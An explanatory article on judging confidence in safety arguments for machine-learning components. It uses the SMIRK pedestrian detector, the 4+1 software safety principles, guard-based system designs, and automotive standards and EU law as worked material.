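# Judging confidence in safety arguments for machine-learning components

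## What does it mean to be confident in a safety argument?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some property people depend on, such as safety or security. A safety case is an assurance case for safety. Standards and regulations require assurance cases in the car industry, railway signalling, nuclear power, defence, and oil and gas, and interest in them is growing in medical devices and commercial aircraft. The organisation that builds a system usually writes the case before the system goes into service, and somebody must then decide whether the argument is good enough to act on. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) frames the difficulty as whether we are confident that the claims are true. This is harder to judge when the system contains a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training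 on data, because nobody wrote down the rule that the component follows.

Several people handle a case before anyone relies on it. Authors set out the claims and collect the evidence. Reviewers, who may be the authors' colleagues, read drafts and look for gaps. An independent assessor from outside the project then judges the case, and an approver accepts or refuses it. In a simple sale the approver is often the customer, according to ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international vocabulary standard 15026-1. In a regulated industry it may be a government body. These people know very different amounts about the system. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a guide from the Safety-Critical Systems Club in Britain, warns authors that reviewers usually know less than they do and lose track of the argument when authors leave out steps that seem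 obvious. It adds that the people who know a system best are often the hardest to convince.

### Drawing the argument

An assurance argument is the reasoning in an assurance case that links the evidence to the claims. The statement that the whole argument has to establish is called the top claim. Many authors draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. In a GSN diagram, a rectangle holds a goal, which is GSN's word for a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which briefly explains how the smaller claims add up to the larger one. A circle holds a solution, which is a reference to a piece of evidence. Other shapes hold context, which fixes the scope of a claim, and assumptions, which authors state without supporting them. Arrows with solid heads run from a claim down to whatever supports it, and arrows with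 hollow heads connect a claim to its context and assumptions. No claim may support itself, even indirectly.

A pedestrian detector is a useful example because a complete safety case for one is public. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues describe SMIRK, an emergency braking system they built to run in a driving simulator. Its radar detects objects ahead. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network uses the camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. The team followed the York process in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), in which developers write an explicit safety case for the learned component alongside the safety work on the whole system. The process required 34 items of evidence and argument, even for one car on an empty road.

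The argument below is a much smaller one, with SMIRK's requirements and data as its raw material.

| GSN element | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim (goal) | The pedestrian detector is acceptably safe for emergency braking in its operational design domain |
| Context | Operational design domain: single-lane rural road, clear daytime weather, at most 70 km/h, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian |
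| Assumption | The radar reports every pedestrian on a collision course |
| Strategy | Argue from what the detector must do, what it learned from, and how well it performs |
| Requirements claim (goal) | A detector that meets its safety requirements keeps the hazards acceptably low |
| Evidence for it (solution) | Hazard analysis and a record of the requirements inspection |
| Data claim (goal) | The training and test images represent the operational design domain |
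| Evidence for it (solution) | Log of how the team generated the images, with results of checks on them |
| Performance claim (goal) | The trained detector meets its performance requirements on images it has never met |
| Evidence for it (solution) | Test report from engineers who took no part in developing the detector |

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to work. SMIRK's domain excludes night, snow and crowds. Borg and colleagues kept it minimal so that they could finish the safety case.

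Suppose testers check the performance claim by showing the detector 1,000 images, each with a pedestrian within 50 metres, and it finds 940 of the pedestrians. The 60 misses are false negatives. Recall, the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, is 94%. The false negative rate is 6%, just inside the 7% limit that Borg and colleagues set at that distance. A false positive is a report of a pedestrian where there is none, and the limit for these is one per thousand images. Either mistake can be fatal. The team's analysis treats a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but an attentive driver can still brake for one, whereas nobody in the car can do much if it brakes suddenly for a pedestrian who isn't there.

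Even these simple terms depend on how testers count detections. The detector marks a pedestrian by drawing a box, and the testers count a hit when the overlap between this box and the true one is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. SMIRK's testers count a box that lands too far off as a false positive, so the 7% limit applies only to pedestrians for whom the detector drew no box. The test report does not support the stronger claim that the limit covers every pedestrian the detector fails to locate.

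A neat diagram of a safety argument does not prove that the argument is sound. SCSC states that GSN only documents an argument that somebody asserts, and that the reader must decide how far to believe the top claim.

### Grounds for justified confidence

ISO/IEC/IEEE define assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". This wording is from the final draft of the edition published in December 2025. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) quotes the same wording from the 2019 edition.

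Under this definition, assurance requires justified confidence, so an approver who feels sure because the developer has a good reputation may have confidence but does not have assurance. The confidence must also be in a claim, which the standard defines as a true-or-false statement that sets limits on a well-defined property under stated conditions. "The detector is good" is therefore not a claim, but "The detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, in clear daylight on a rural road" is close to one.

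Assurance confidence is how far a person is justified in believing that the claims of an assurance argument are true. Its counterpart, assurance uncertainty, is a lack of knowledge about whether the argument is complete and valid.

ISO/IEC/IEEE ask for a sound safety argument, in which every premise is true and the premises together guarantee the conclusion. SCSC treat assurance arguments as generally inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion probable but not certain. The argument for the detector fits SCSC's account better. All three sub-claims could be true and the detector could still miss a walker half hidden by his ladder, because no finite set of test images covers everything that can appear on a rural road. An assessor therefore has to judge how well the premises support the conclusion, as well as whether they are true.

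### Four things that go by the name of confidence

People who work on learned components use the word "confidence" for at least four quantities, and they can easily switch between them without noticing. Assurance confidence is the one that matters for approving a system. It depends on the argument and on who is judging it. If a reviewer finds a serious mistake in the test report, assurance confidence should drop immediately, even though the component has not changed.

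The probability that the component fails depends on the detector and the roads where it is used, whether or not anyone has measured it. A claim often includes this probability, as with the 7%. An assessor with excellent evidence may be almost certain that the detector misses between 5% and 7% of pedestrians, in which case assurance confidence in the claim is high even though the detector misses many pedestrians. Conversely, if the developers of a superb detector have lost their test records, its probability of failure is low but the approver has no good grounds for believing so. ISO/IEC/IEEE make a similar distinction in defining an integrity level as a degree of confidence that a system meets a requirement for reducing risk. A note to the definition distinguishes this confidence from the likelihood that the system meets the requirement, but calls the two closely related.

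A probability of failure also needs a unit, such as per image, per run of images or per encounter, or nobody can check it. A miss in one image need not cause a collision, since SMIRK's camera takes ten images a second. One of SMIRK's requirements is that in 99% of runs of five consecutive images, the detector misses any given pedestrian within 80 metres at most once.

The confidence level of a statistical test describes the testing procedure. Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in all 42 independent trials. A detector that misses 7% of pedestrians would do this with probability 0.93^42, or about 4.7%, so the testers can state at the 95% confidence level that the miss rate is below 7%. Such a procedure would give a false result at most about one time in twenty. But the calculation assumes, without testing, that the trials are independent and that they resemble the detector's real work.

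SMIRK shows how much can depend on those conditions. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so a count of images greatly overstates the number of independent trials. The final test set also contains only three human figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Borg and colleagues kept these figures out of the training data, which makes the test fairer. Each figure appears in 616 scenarios, for a total of 1,848 scenarios with a pedestrian. Adding more scenarios with the same three figures could bring the statistical confidence level arbitrarily close to 100%, but assurance confidence would hardly increase, because the testers would learn very little about a fourth pedestrian who looks different.

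The model score is the number that a learned component attaches to its own output. SMIRK's detector scores each box, and the system treats the object as a pedestrian only if the score reaches 0.448. The developers chose this cut-off after running the detector on 27,843 images, to keep false positives within their limit. A higher cut-off would produce fewer false positives but miss more pedestrians. A score of 0.448 can't be read as a 44.8% chance that a pedestrian is there unless someone has compared the scores with what was in the images.

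Developers routinely call a detector's score for an object a confidence score, which is easy to mistake for confidence in the safety argument. Borg and colleagues, for example, write that SMIRK brakes if it is "confident that the object is a pedestrian". A detector could give 0.95 to a traffic cone, which is why SMIRK has a second network that rejects images unlike the training data. It could also give 0.46 to a real pedestrian at the edge of the picture, and the car would brake correctly. An assessor could not tell from either score how far to believe the safety case.

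### Where doubt enters

Low assurance confidence can have quite different causes, so it helps to identify where in the argument the doubt lies. SCSC provide a symbol for this, a small solid square called an assurance claim point, which marks a place where a separate argument gives reasons to believe the main one. Authors can place the square on a piece of evidence, a step of support, or a link to context. Herd and colleagues similarly form separate opinions about evidence, inferential steps and assumptions.

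Doubt about evidence is doubt that the evidence is what it appears to be. The testers may have run the wrong version of the detector, or the test images may be mislabelled. SMIRK's simulator produces its own labels, which avoids human labelling errors, but a script then converts those labels into boxes. A bug in the script could shift the boxes in both the training and test images, and the detector would score well because it was tested against the same incorrect boxes it had learned from.

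A reasoning step can fail even when all the evidence is perfect. SCSC give the example of a driver doing 80 miles per hour, who seems to be breaking the speed limit. If the road is private, that inference is wrong even though the speed is correct. In the detector's argument, a reviewer could object that the three sub-claims do not cover the top claim, because none of them concerns what happens once engineers connect the detector to a radar and brakes. AMLAS has a whole stage for this integration. Better test results would not answer the objection, and the argument would need a fourth sub-claim.

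Doubt can also arise about whether the system will operate in the context the argument assumes. If the radar fails to report a pedestrian, the detector never examines the image, so the car does not brake even though all three sub-claims remain true. The same applies when a driver sets off at dusk, outside the operational design domain. Narrowing the context reduces this doubt but makes the argument less useful, as in SCSC's extreme example of a system that is safe on Tuesdays.

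SCSC caution that critics often attack evidence that is valid in itself when they actually object to its use in the argument. The mistake matters because rerunning a test can fix bad evidence but not a bad inference, which needs a new argument.

A confidence assessment method is any procedure for judging or raising assurance confidence. Three kinds are common. In peer review, other qualified people read the case and look for errors and gaps. A second kind uses defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning, such as "the test set contains only three human figures". Whoever wrote the case must then answer each defeater or openly accept it. A quantitative method assigns numbers to how strongly the parts of an argument should be believed and uses them to calculate a number for the top claim.

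## Why is it harder to be confident about a learned component?

Bad evidence, weak reasoning and false assumptions can undermine any safety argument. Engineers have spent decades working out how to reduce doubts about these for software that people write line by line. Their methods mostly rely on a written description of what the software should do and on code that someone else can read to see how it does it, both of which are usually impossible to get for a learned component.

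Hawkins, Habli and Kelly (2013), in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, drew four principles from the standards for aircraft, railway and car software, and added one that applies across the other four. They regard these "4+1" principles as the core of any justification of software safety, whatever the industry. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, describe gaps that must be closed before AI-based systems can be assured as well as conventional safety-critical systems. AI-based systems have such a gap under every one of the 4+1 principles.

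### The 4+1 principles

Principle 1 is that safety requirements must address the ways software can contribute to hazards. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's body. A fault called key bounce can make the pump register one keystroke as several, so a nurse who enters 10 millilitres an hour sets the pump to 100. An engineer who knows about this fault can write a precise requirement against it, and a tester can check that the pump meets the requirement.

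The developers of a pedestrian detector can write that it must not miss pedestrians, but they can't write down which patterns of pixels are pedestrians, which is largely why they use machine learning. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, observes that the specification of a learned component is a set of training examples. It is much harder for a reviewer to notice what is missing from 100,000 images than from a written requirement.

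Engineers then split each requirement into more detailed ones, and Principle 2 is that these must preserve the original requirement's intent. Conventional software can fail here too. When a Lufthansa Airbus landed at Warsaw in 1993, its software was supposed to allow the spoilers and thrust reversers to work only on the ground, a sensible requirement. In the detailed version, the spoilers required either more than 12 tons of weight on each main landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots, and the reversers required the weight condition. The aircraft touched down tilted to one side on a very wet runway, with weight on only one gear and the wheel sliding. Neither condition held, the aircraft ran off the runway, and two people died. The software had met its specification, but afterwards anyone could look at the two conditions and see why they were wrong.

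*Three Reasons Why* (Fang and Johnson, 2019) explains why it is harder to be confident about a learned component by comparing a warehouse vehicle that follows a magnetic strip with one that has to recognise people. Let S be the true state of the world and Ŝ(X) the reading from sensor X. For the strip, Ŝ(X) + ε = S, where ε is a measurement error that engineers can bound. A requirement on the reading therefore becomes a requirement on the sensor, which they can test by itself.

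No sensor measures "a person" directly, though. A camera gives colour values, and some function F has to turn them into a judgement, so the relationship becomes roughly F(Ŝ(X)) + ε<sub>F</sub> = S. Nobody knows how to write F, so developers train a network to approximate it. The network's behaviour depends on the distribution of the data, the accuracy of the sensor and the model's parameters. Fang and Johnson conclude that safety requirements cannot be traced through F. For example, developers cannot derive the value of a particular weight in the network from the requirement "do not hit people".

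Software must also satisfy its requirements, which is Principle 3. Developers of conventional software combine testing, expert review and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program has some property). Hawkins and colleagues admit that all of these have limits, and that poor testing contributed to the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software probably shut down the descent engines too early. The limits are tighter for learned components. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, explain that formal verification can cover every input within a small distance of a chosen sample, but that it scaled only to a small part or a simplified version of the input space. Such a proof can show that slight noise will not change the detector's answer for one image, but not how the detector will respond to a pedestrian who looks nothing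 like the one in that image.

The National Academies committee compares 97% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark in which a model names the object in a photograph, with the error rate of 10<sup>−9</sup> that it calls a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The comparison is rough, because the 3% error rate is a share of photographs, while in aviation 10<sup>−9</sup> is a rate of catastrophic failures per hour. Still, the committee's conclusion that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap alone does not depend on the exact figure.

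Under Principle 4, developers must identify and mitigate anything hazardous that the software might do but that no requirement mentions. In 2005 a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur gave its pilots false warnings, and its autopilot behaved dangerously. One of its accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly ignored it since. But a restart erased the record of the failure, so when the backup accelerometer failed, the software started using the broken one again. A careful engineer could have found this flaw by asking what happens after a restart.

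Few parts of a large neural network can be examined with such questions. The National Academies committee explains that nobody can inspect a network's internals to find errors or gaps in what it has learned. Its example is AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, which classified a school bus as an ostrich after researchers altered the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Developers can retrain a network on such pictures, but they cannot find a faulty line of code and correct it, and they have no list of the other pictures that would cause the same error.

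The last principle, 4+1, is that confidence in all of this should be proportional to how much the software contributes to risk. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one. Because the two can fail independently, assessors could accept somewhat less confidence in the software. To apply this principle, an assessor has to know how much confidence the evidence provides. Burton and Herd reported in 2023 that the industry had no consensus on which methods suffice for judging a learned component in a safety-critical role. An assessor might therefore know how much confidence a detector needs but be unable to tell whether the evidence provides it.

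### From complexity to doubt

Burton and Herd trace these difficulties to a chain of causes that starts with complexity in the environment, in observations of it, and in the model. A city street contains more situations than anyone can list. Observations are imperfect because sensors have limited range and resolution, and every dataset is only a sample. The model may have millions of parameters, which makes its behaviour hard to predict.

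Complexity then leads to two kinds of shortcoming. Burton and Herd name them after terms in ISO 21448, a car-industry standard for hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. A specification insufficiency is a flaw in the description of what the component should do, such as a missing requirement or an acceptance limit that is too lenient. A performance insufficiency means the component fails to do what it should. For example, the detector may perform poorly on scenes unlike its training data, or give different answers to two nearly identical images. Either kind can stay hidden until the car encounters what the standard calls a triggering condition, such as glare from a low sun.

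Many specification insufficiencies come from the semantic gap, the difference between what designers intend and what they specify. For example, the designers of an emergency braking system intend that the car should not run anybody over, but they specify that the system should detect pedestrians. If asked about a man lying in the road, a toddler on a tricycle or a person in a carnival costume, they would immediately say that the car must brake for all of them. But nobody can think of every such case in advance.

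Handing a decision from a person to a machine widens the gap. A driving instructor can simply tell a learner to watch out for pedestrians, because the learner already knows what people are and why they matter. The detector has only pixel values and labels. Burton and Herd call "pedestrian" an emergent concept because it isn't a property of any individual pixel.

They also put the problem in mathematical form. Let A be the assumptions about where the system operates, and G the guarantee that the model M has to meet. Ideally, G(i, M(i)) would be true for every input i that satisfies A. No realistic model achieves this, so the developers aim instead for a probability:

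P(G(i, M(i)) is true, given that A(i) holds) ≥ AC

Here AC is the acceptance criterion, such as 93% for a detector that may miss at most 7% of pedestrians. The probability depends on how often each kind of input occurs in real use, and for a system as complex as a self-driving car, nobody fully knows that. Testers have to estimate a failure rate from the samples they have, usually counting each sample equally. They often cannot check G directly either, so they measure a property they expect to correlate with it, such as robustness to noise. Assurance uncertainty is then uncertainty about how far the estimated failure rate is from the real one.

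### One kind of pedestrian goes missing

Suppose the developers of a detector like SMIRK's never think of wheelchair users, so none appear in the training or test images. We can trace this omission through the claims about requirements, data and performance in the earlier example's safety argument.

The hazard analysis correctly identifies missing a pedestrian as a hazard. Inspectors find nothing wrong with the requirement, because most people would agree that "pedestrian" includes someone in a wheelchair. The team then confirms that its images include every kind of pedestrian on its list. Independent engineers test the detector, which again misses 60 of 1,000 pedestrians, inside the 7% limit. All of the evidence is genuine, and everyone has followed the process. The engineers' independence has not helped, because their test images are based on the same list, which leaves out people in wheelchairs.

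Now suppose wheelchair users are 2% of the pedestrians the car meets, and the detector misses 60% of them. The real miss rate is 0.98 × 6% + 0.02 × 60%, or about 7.1%, so the performance claim is false. The overall rate is only slightly worse than claimed, but a wheelchair user is ten times as likely to go undetected as anyone else. More images from the same source would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

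Checking for unfamiliar inputs during operation might not help. SMIRK's second network filters out images unlike the training data, which includes nothing like a wheelchair user, so it could prevent the car from braking even when the detector had found the person. Burton and Herd find several weaknesses in arguments that rely on such checks. Developers must define familiar inputs before they can define unfamiliar ones, unfamiliar inputs are rare, and it is hard to show that unfamiliarity caused a given error.

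Burton and Herd grade doubts like these on a four-level scale borrowed from the economist Sheila Dow. The lowest level is ordinary chance, and the second is how precisely the evidence determines a probability. The third is whether the evidence is complete enough to support the judgement at all. The fourth is whether people understand the situation well enough to know what complete evidence would look like. In the example, the test statistics deal well with the first two levels. The test set's lack of wheelchair users is a problem at the third level. The developers' ignorance of that lack is a problem at the fourth, where Burton and Herd think only qualitative judgement is possible. They think an argument deserves high confidence only if the uncertainty is mild at all four levels.

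One suggestion is to require a pedestrian detector to find every obstacle, human or not. This would protect a wheelchair user even if nobody had thought of wheelchairs, but the car would also brake needlessly for traffic cones. Other suggestions are to restrict the environment further and to keep collecting observations once the system is in use.

### Is a convincing argument possible at all?

Burton and Herd argue that confidence in a learned component depends on how well people understand the task and the system. If the task is simple and well defined, a convincing argument might be possible even for an opaque neural network. If the environment is messy but engineers understand the system's behaviour well, an argument that they keep developing and checking may eventually become convincing. When the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, Burton and Herd consider a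 convincing argument "not conceivable based on current methods and technologies". A deep network that has to recognise people on any city street seems to belong in this group.

At least one project has succeeded on an easy problem. Burton and Herd describe work from 2021 in which Burton and other colleagues built what they judged to be a comprehensive and convincing safety case for a learned function in a car's chassis control. They had chosen a simple function and a simple learning method, and could establish the relevant properties of both with high certainty.

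*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) proposes building the assurance case on a causal model of safety, with four categories of evidence and a structured way to combine them. Burton and Herd develop this into a working routine by adding a safety analysis to each round of the developers' usual cycle of collecting data, training and evaluating. The analysis is used to identify what caused the errors and whether they could violate a safety requirement. The findings become new requirements for the data, the design or the tests. If the errors are still not reduced enough, the developers go back to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who might add a second sensor and relax the requirements on the first.

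This approach is useful because knowing the cause of some failures can reveal others that nobody has seen yet. If an analysis of the 60 missed pedestrians finds that many were crouching or sitting, the analyst might suspect that the detector relies on an upright outline and so might also miss people in wheelchairs. A larger test set drawn from the old list would not have led the analyst to consider wheelchair users.

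But the analyst has to identify the cause correctly, and the internals of a large network are little help with this. The National Academies committee says research is still needed on practical ways to detect non-causal relationships in what a model has learned, and on scalable ways to explain its predictions. The approach also depends on the properties developers measure determining whether the system is safe. Fang and Johnson doubted this in 2019. A published safety argument, co-authored by Burton, included the goal that a function should be robust against shifts in its environment, and they objected that nobody had said what evidence would show this. They added that a learned component can meet its own requirements in a system that is still unsafe. Burton and Herd partly accept the point, since they ask anyone who proposes a new metric to state how it bears on the safety requirements.

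Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that engineers can justify strong confidence in a conventional critical system because they understand how it works. Testing has a supporting role in their view, since tests alone cannot establish the very low failure rates required. They consider this kind of understanding infeasible for learned components. So instead of arguing that the component is trustworthy, they would design the rest of the system so that its safety depends on the component as little as possible. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they describe the aim as "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI".

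Their main tool is the guard, a separate component that checks the learned one while the system is running and steps in when necessary. For example, an unmanned aircraft may be safe as long as it stays within a set block of airspace. A learned component can fly it, while a conventional navigation system tracks its position and a conventional guidance system takes over if it reaches the boundary. The safety argument then needs almost no claims about the learned component. The reasoning is similar to that at Sizewell B, where an independent system reduced the confidence needed in the software.

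This works because the guard can determine the aircraft's position without any machine learning. A car's guard has to locate people. Suppose it checks each planned manoeuvre against the car's internal map of its surroundings, and the learned perception system has missed a pedestrian. The pedestrian is then missing from the map too, so the guard allows the car to drive straight ahead. The guard would be useless in this situation even if engineers had proved that it checks manoeuvres against the map correctly.

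Engineers could build the guard with a radar but no neural network and have it brake for anything in the way. Bloomfield and Rushby think conventional methods could assure such a guard, but they call its interventions crude. It would also fail to prevent many accidents. One American study sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, and tests by the American Automobile Association found that existing emergency braking did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. In SMIRK, such a guard would bring back the needless braking that the neural network was meant to avoid.

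Another option is to add a second learned perception system, built differently from the first. If each failed once in 10,000 demands, and the failures were independent, both would fail together once in 100 million demands. Bloomfield and Rushby reject this calculation because nobody can feasibly show that the failures are independent, and some scenes are hard for any system. They cite an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them under a Cruise self-driving taxi, which then dragged the victim several yards. Probably nobody's test data included such an accident. Two detectors could also share a blind spot for wheelchair users if both development teams forgot about them.

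Combining several sources of information can also cause failures. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software kept reclassifying her, alternating between vehicle and unspecified object and later switching to bicycle, so it never determined where she was heading. Bloomfield and Rushby blame a particularly poor method of combining the sensors. They say that better methods have replaced it, but that nobody knows how to provide assurance for those either.

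Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several layers of protection for such systems, as in a nuclear power station. A learned system does the driving, and a second one, built differently and focused on safety, intervenes early when something looks wrong. A conventionally engineered backup protects against failures of both. The safety argument then depends on the backup, and has to show only that the learned layers seldom need it, which is a much weaker claim. To make the backup's job easier, they suggest having several backups, each specialised for a narrow set of conditions such as slow traffic or motorway driving, and a detector that selects the right one. That detector needs assurance too, though its task may be simple enough to do without machine learning.

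The layered design still requires a backup that recognises every serious hazard and has a safe response to it. This is realistic where people can define safety in simple physical terms, such as staying inside a boundary. Where they cannot, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest changing the system, for instance by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track instead of letting it share the road. This is very close to Burton and Herd's advice to restrict the environment. The two camps therefore disagree more about where further work should go than about what can be assured today. Burton and Herd expect that better analysis and experience in use will let engineers gradually lift the restrictions. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome better components but don't want the safety argument to depend on them, though they admit that a car needs some learned perception. Neither camp has a convincing safety argument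 for a car that must recognise people on an open street and has no adequate backup.

The National Academies committee, which describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, supports parts of both positions. It expects that learned components will never be perfect, and tells safety engineers to design systems that reach the required failure rate even though the components can't, for instance by adding radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). It also wants better components, in particular ones that estimate their uncertainty about each input reliably enough that low uncertainty guarantees high accuracy. Both camps would benefit, since these estimates could trigger a guard when it is needed, and developers could use them to find situations their specification had failed to cover.

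The National Academies committee cautions, however, that methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs work only if the training data varies in all the important ways in which new inputs will differ, and nobody can check this before the system is in use. These methods could therefore fail on the wheelchair user too. The committee still wants manufacturers to demonstrate that a system is sufficiently safe before it goes into broad use, instead of leaving investigators to find out after accidents. It expects that existing ways of managing risk may not be enough for this, and that learned components will need new mechanisms for establishing confidence.

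## What do standards and certifiers ask for?

The principle that confidence should be proportional to risk does not specify how much confidence a particular system needs, or who decides. The main standards and laws for cars and machinery treat these questions differently. A notified body, in the last two rows, is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products.

| Standard or law | What counts as enough | Who decides |
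|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018), on faults in car electronics and software | The measures listed for the function's integrity level, from A to D | The manufacturer, after a safety assessment that is more independent at higher levels |
| ISO 21448 (2022), on car hazards that arise without a fault | Evidence that the risk meets acceptance criteria, often numerical | The manufacturer, who also chooses the criteria |
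| ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024), on AI in road vehicles | A convincing assurance argument that no unreasonable risk remains | The manufacturer and its assessors |
| UL 4600 (first issued in 2020), on autonomous products | A reasonably complete and well-formed safety case | The developer, with an independent assessor |
| EU Machinery Regulation (applies from 20 January 2027) | Conformity with essential health and safety requirements | The manufacturer, or a notified body for some products |
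| EU AI Act (in force since 2024, high-risk duties postponed) | An acceptable remaining risk, plus duties on matters such as data and accuracy | The provider, and a notified body where product law requires one |

None of the standards or certifiers sets a minimum level of confidence in a safety argument. ISO 26262 comes closest, because its integrity levels determine how much work developers must do.

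### Why integrity levels do not transfer

To find the level, engineers rate each way a function could fail by how badly people could be hurt, how often the dangerous situation occurs and whether the driver could still avoid harm. Tables in the standard then list suitable development and testing measures for each level. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, works similarly, with safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4. An assessor then mainly has to check whether the developers applied the right measures, because the committee that wrote the tables has already judged those measures to be enough.

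Writing new tables for machine learning is hard, as Adler and Klaes (2022) explain in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*. At each level, the new measures should be as effective as the existing ones are for ordinary software, but the standards contain no metric for how effective the existing ones are. IEC 61508 attaches failure probabilities to its levels, but developers use these only for random hardware faults, such as a component wearing out. Software faults are systematic, meaning built into the design, so these probabilities do not apply to them.

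Applying the failure limits anyway would rule out learned components at the highest level, SIL 4, where a function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Even after developers had applied many of the usual measures, Adler and Klaes in 2022 put models' error rate on common classification tasks between one in ten and one in 1,000, which makes the best models at least ten times too unreliable.

Some of the old measures also become meaningless. Standards usually require testers to check how much of the source code their tests have run, because code that hasn't been run may contain a function nobody asked for. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) points out that a typical model's code has a very simple flow, so a single random input can run most of it. A pedestrian detector could therefore do well on this check after processing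 one photograph. Thomas and Conrad think a learned component might reach the lowest class of software quality, or perhaps the first real integrity level, with better methods. The design of the surrounding system would have to provide the rest of the required integrity.

### Standards built around an argument

Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer sets the numerical targets. A manufacturer might decide that its cars must crash less often than human drivers do, and use that target to work out how much testing they need. This approach is more flexible than a table of measures, but the manufacturer then has to defend the target as well as the evidence.

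ISO/PAS 8800 makes the assurance argument a central product of development. Developers gather evidence for it while they choose and design the AI system, specify and collect data, analyse safety, and test. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) observe in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify which AI safety requirements a system must fulfil. Two manufacturers could therefore follow it and set quite different limits for missed pedestrians.

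UL 4600 is meant for assessing the safety case of a whole autonomous product, and that case can include evidence of compliance with the car standards. It covers the topics a case should address and the pitfalls to avoid, and it uses safety performance indicators to check claims once the product is in service. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) concludes that following guidance of this kind can hardly guarantee that an argument will be strong enough or that a notified body will accept it.

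DNV, a Norwegian certification company, has published a recommended practice for AI-enabled systems, DNV-RP-0671. As DNV's *AssuranceOps* describes it, the assurance team first finds out what matters to the system's stakeholders and turns this into claims. The team then plans how to support the claims, gathers evidence and assesses whether confidence in them is justified. If it isn't, the developers may have to change the system. The team repeats this whenever the system changes or new evidence appears. DNV's process explicitly assesses confidence in the assurance, which few of the other regimes do, but the description gives no threshold for justified confidence.

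### European law

A manufacturer that sells machinery in the European Union must meet broad legal requirements. If it follows harmonised standards, which are European standards written to support a law, the authorities presume that the product conforms. These standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that doesn't use them must show in another way that the product is safe.

The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Wolny and colleagues take this to mean components that keep learning after sale, which would exclude a detector whose training has finished. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, apply it to any safety component that uses machine learning, but note that neither the Regulation nor the AI Act clarifies the term.

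Suppose a camera stops a machine when it detects people nearby, using a network that no longer learns. On Wolny and colleagues' reading, the camera may still need assessment by a notified body if no harmonised standard covers it. That would make it high-risk under the AI Act, which treats a safety component as high-risk if product law requires an outside assessment. If a committee later publishes a suitable standard, the camera could lose its high-risk status without becoming any safer.

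For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider also has duties concerning data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Locherer and colleagues describe how a notified body can examine the documentation, datasets and model, and ask for more evidence. They also find that such systems, unlike traditional software, lack a concrete, systematic assessment method that notified bodies accept.

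Both groups describe the AI Act as it stood before an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026. The amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply more than ten months before any of the postponed duties.

More fundamentally, Wolny and colleagues object that neither law contains an argument for why a product that meets its requirements is safe. They suggest that manufacturers provide this argument in a safety case.

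### Splitting the argument in two

Claims in a safety case often contain the word "sufficient", and Wolny and colleagues report that this caused trouble for Klaes and others when they applied AMLAS. A claim that the system is sufficiently safe leads to claims that the training data is sufficiently good and the model sufficiently correct. But how good the data has to be depends on the model, so an assessor cannot settle the claims one at a time.

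One alternative is to split the argument near the top into two claims, each with its own risk acceptance criterion (a rule for deciding what risk is tolerable). The first is that the component meets a numerical safety target at a stated statistical confidence level. The second is that the developers have made the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

Several criteria can set the target. Under minimum endogenous mortality, a new system must not add significantly to the risk of death that people already face. The GAMAB criterion (a French abbreviation) requires a system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, but many AI systems have no technical predecessor. A positive risk balance compares the system with the people who do the job now, and can give a less demanding target.

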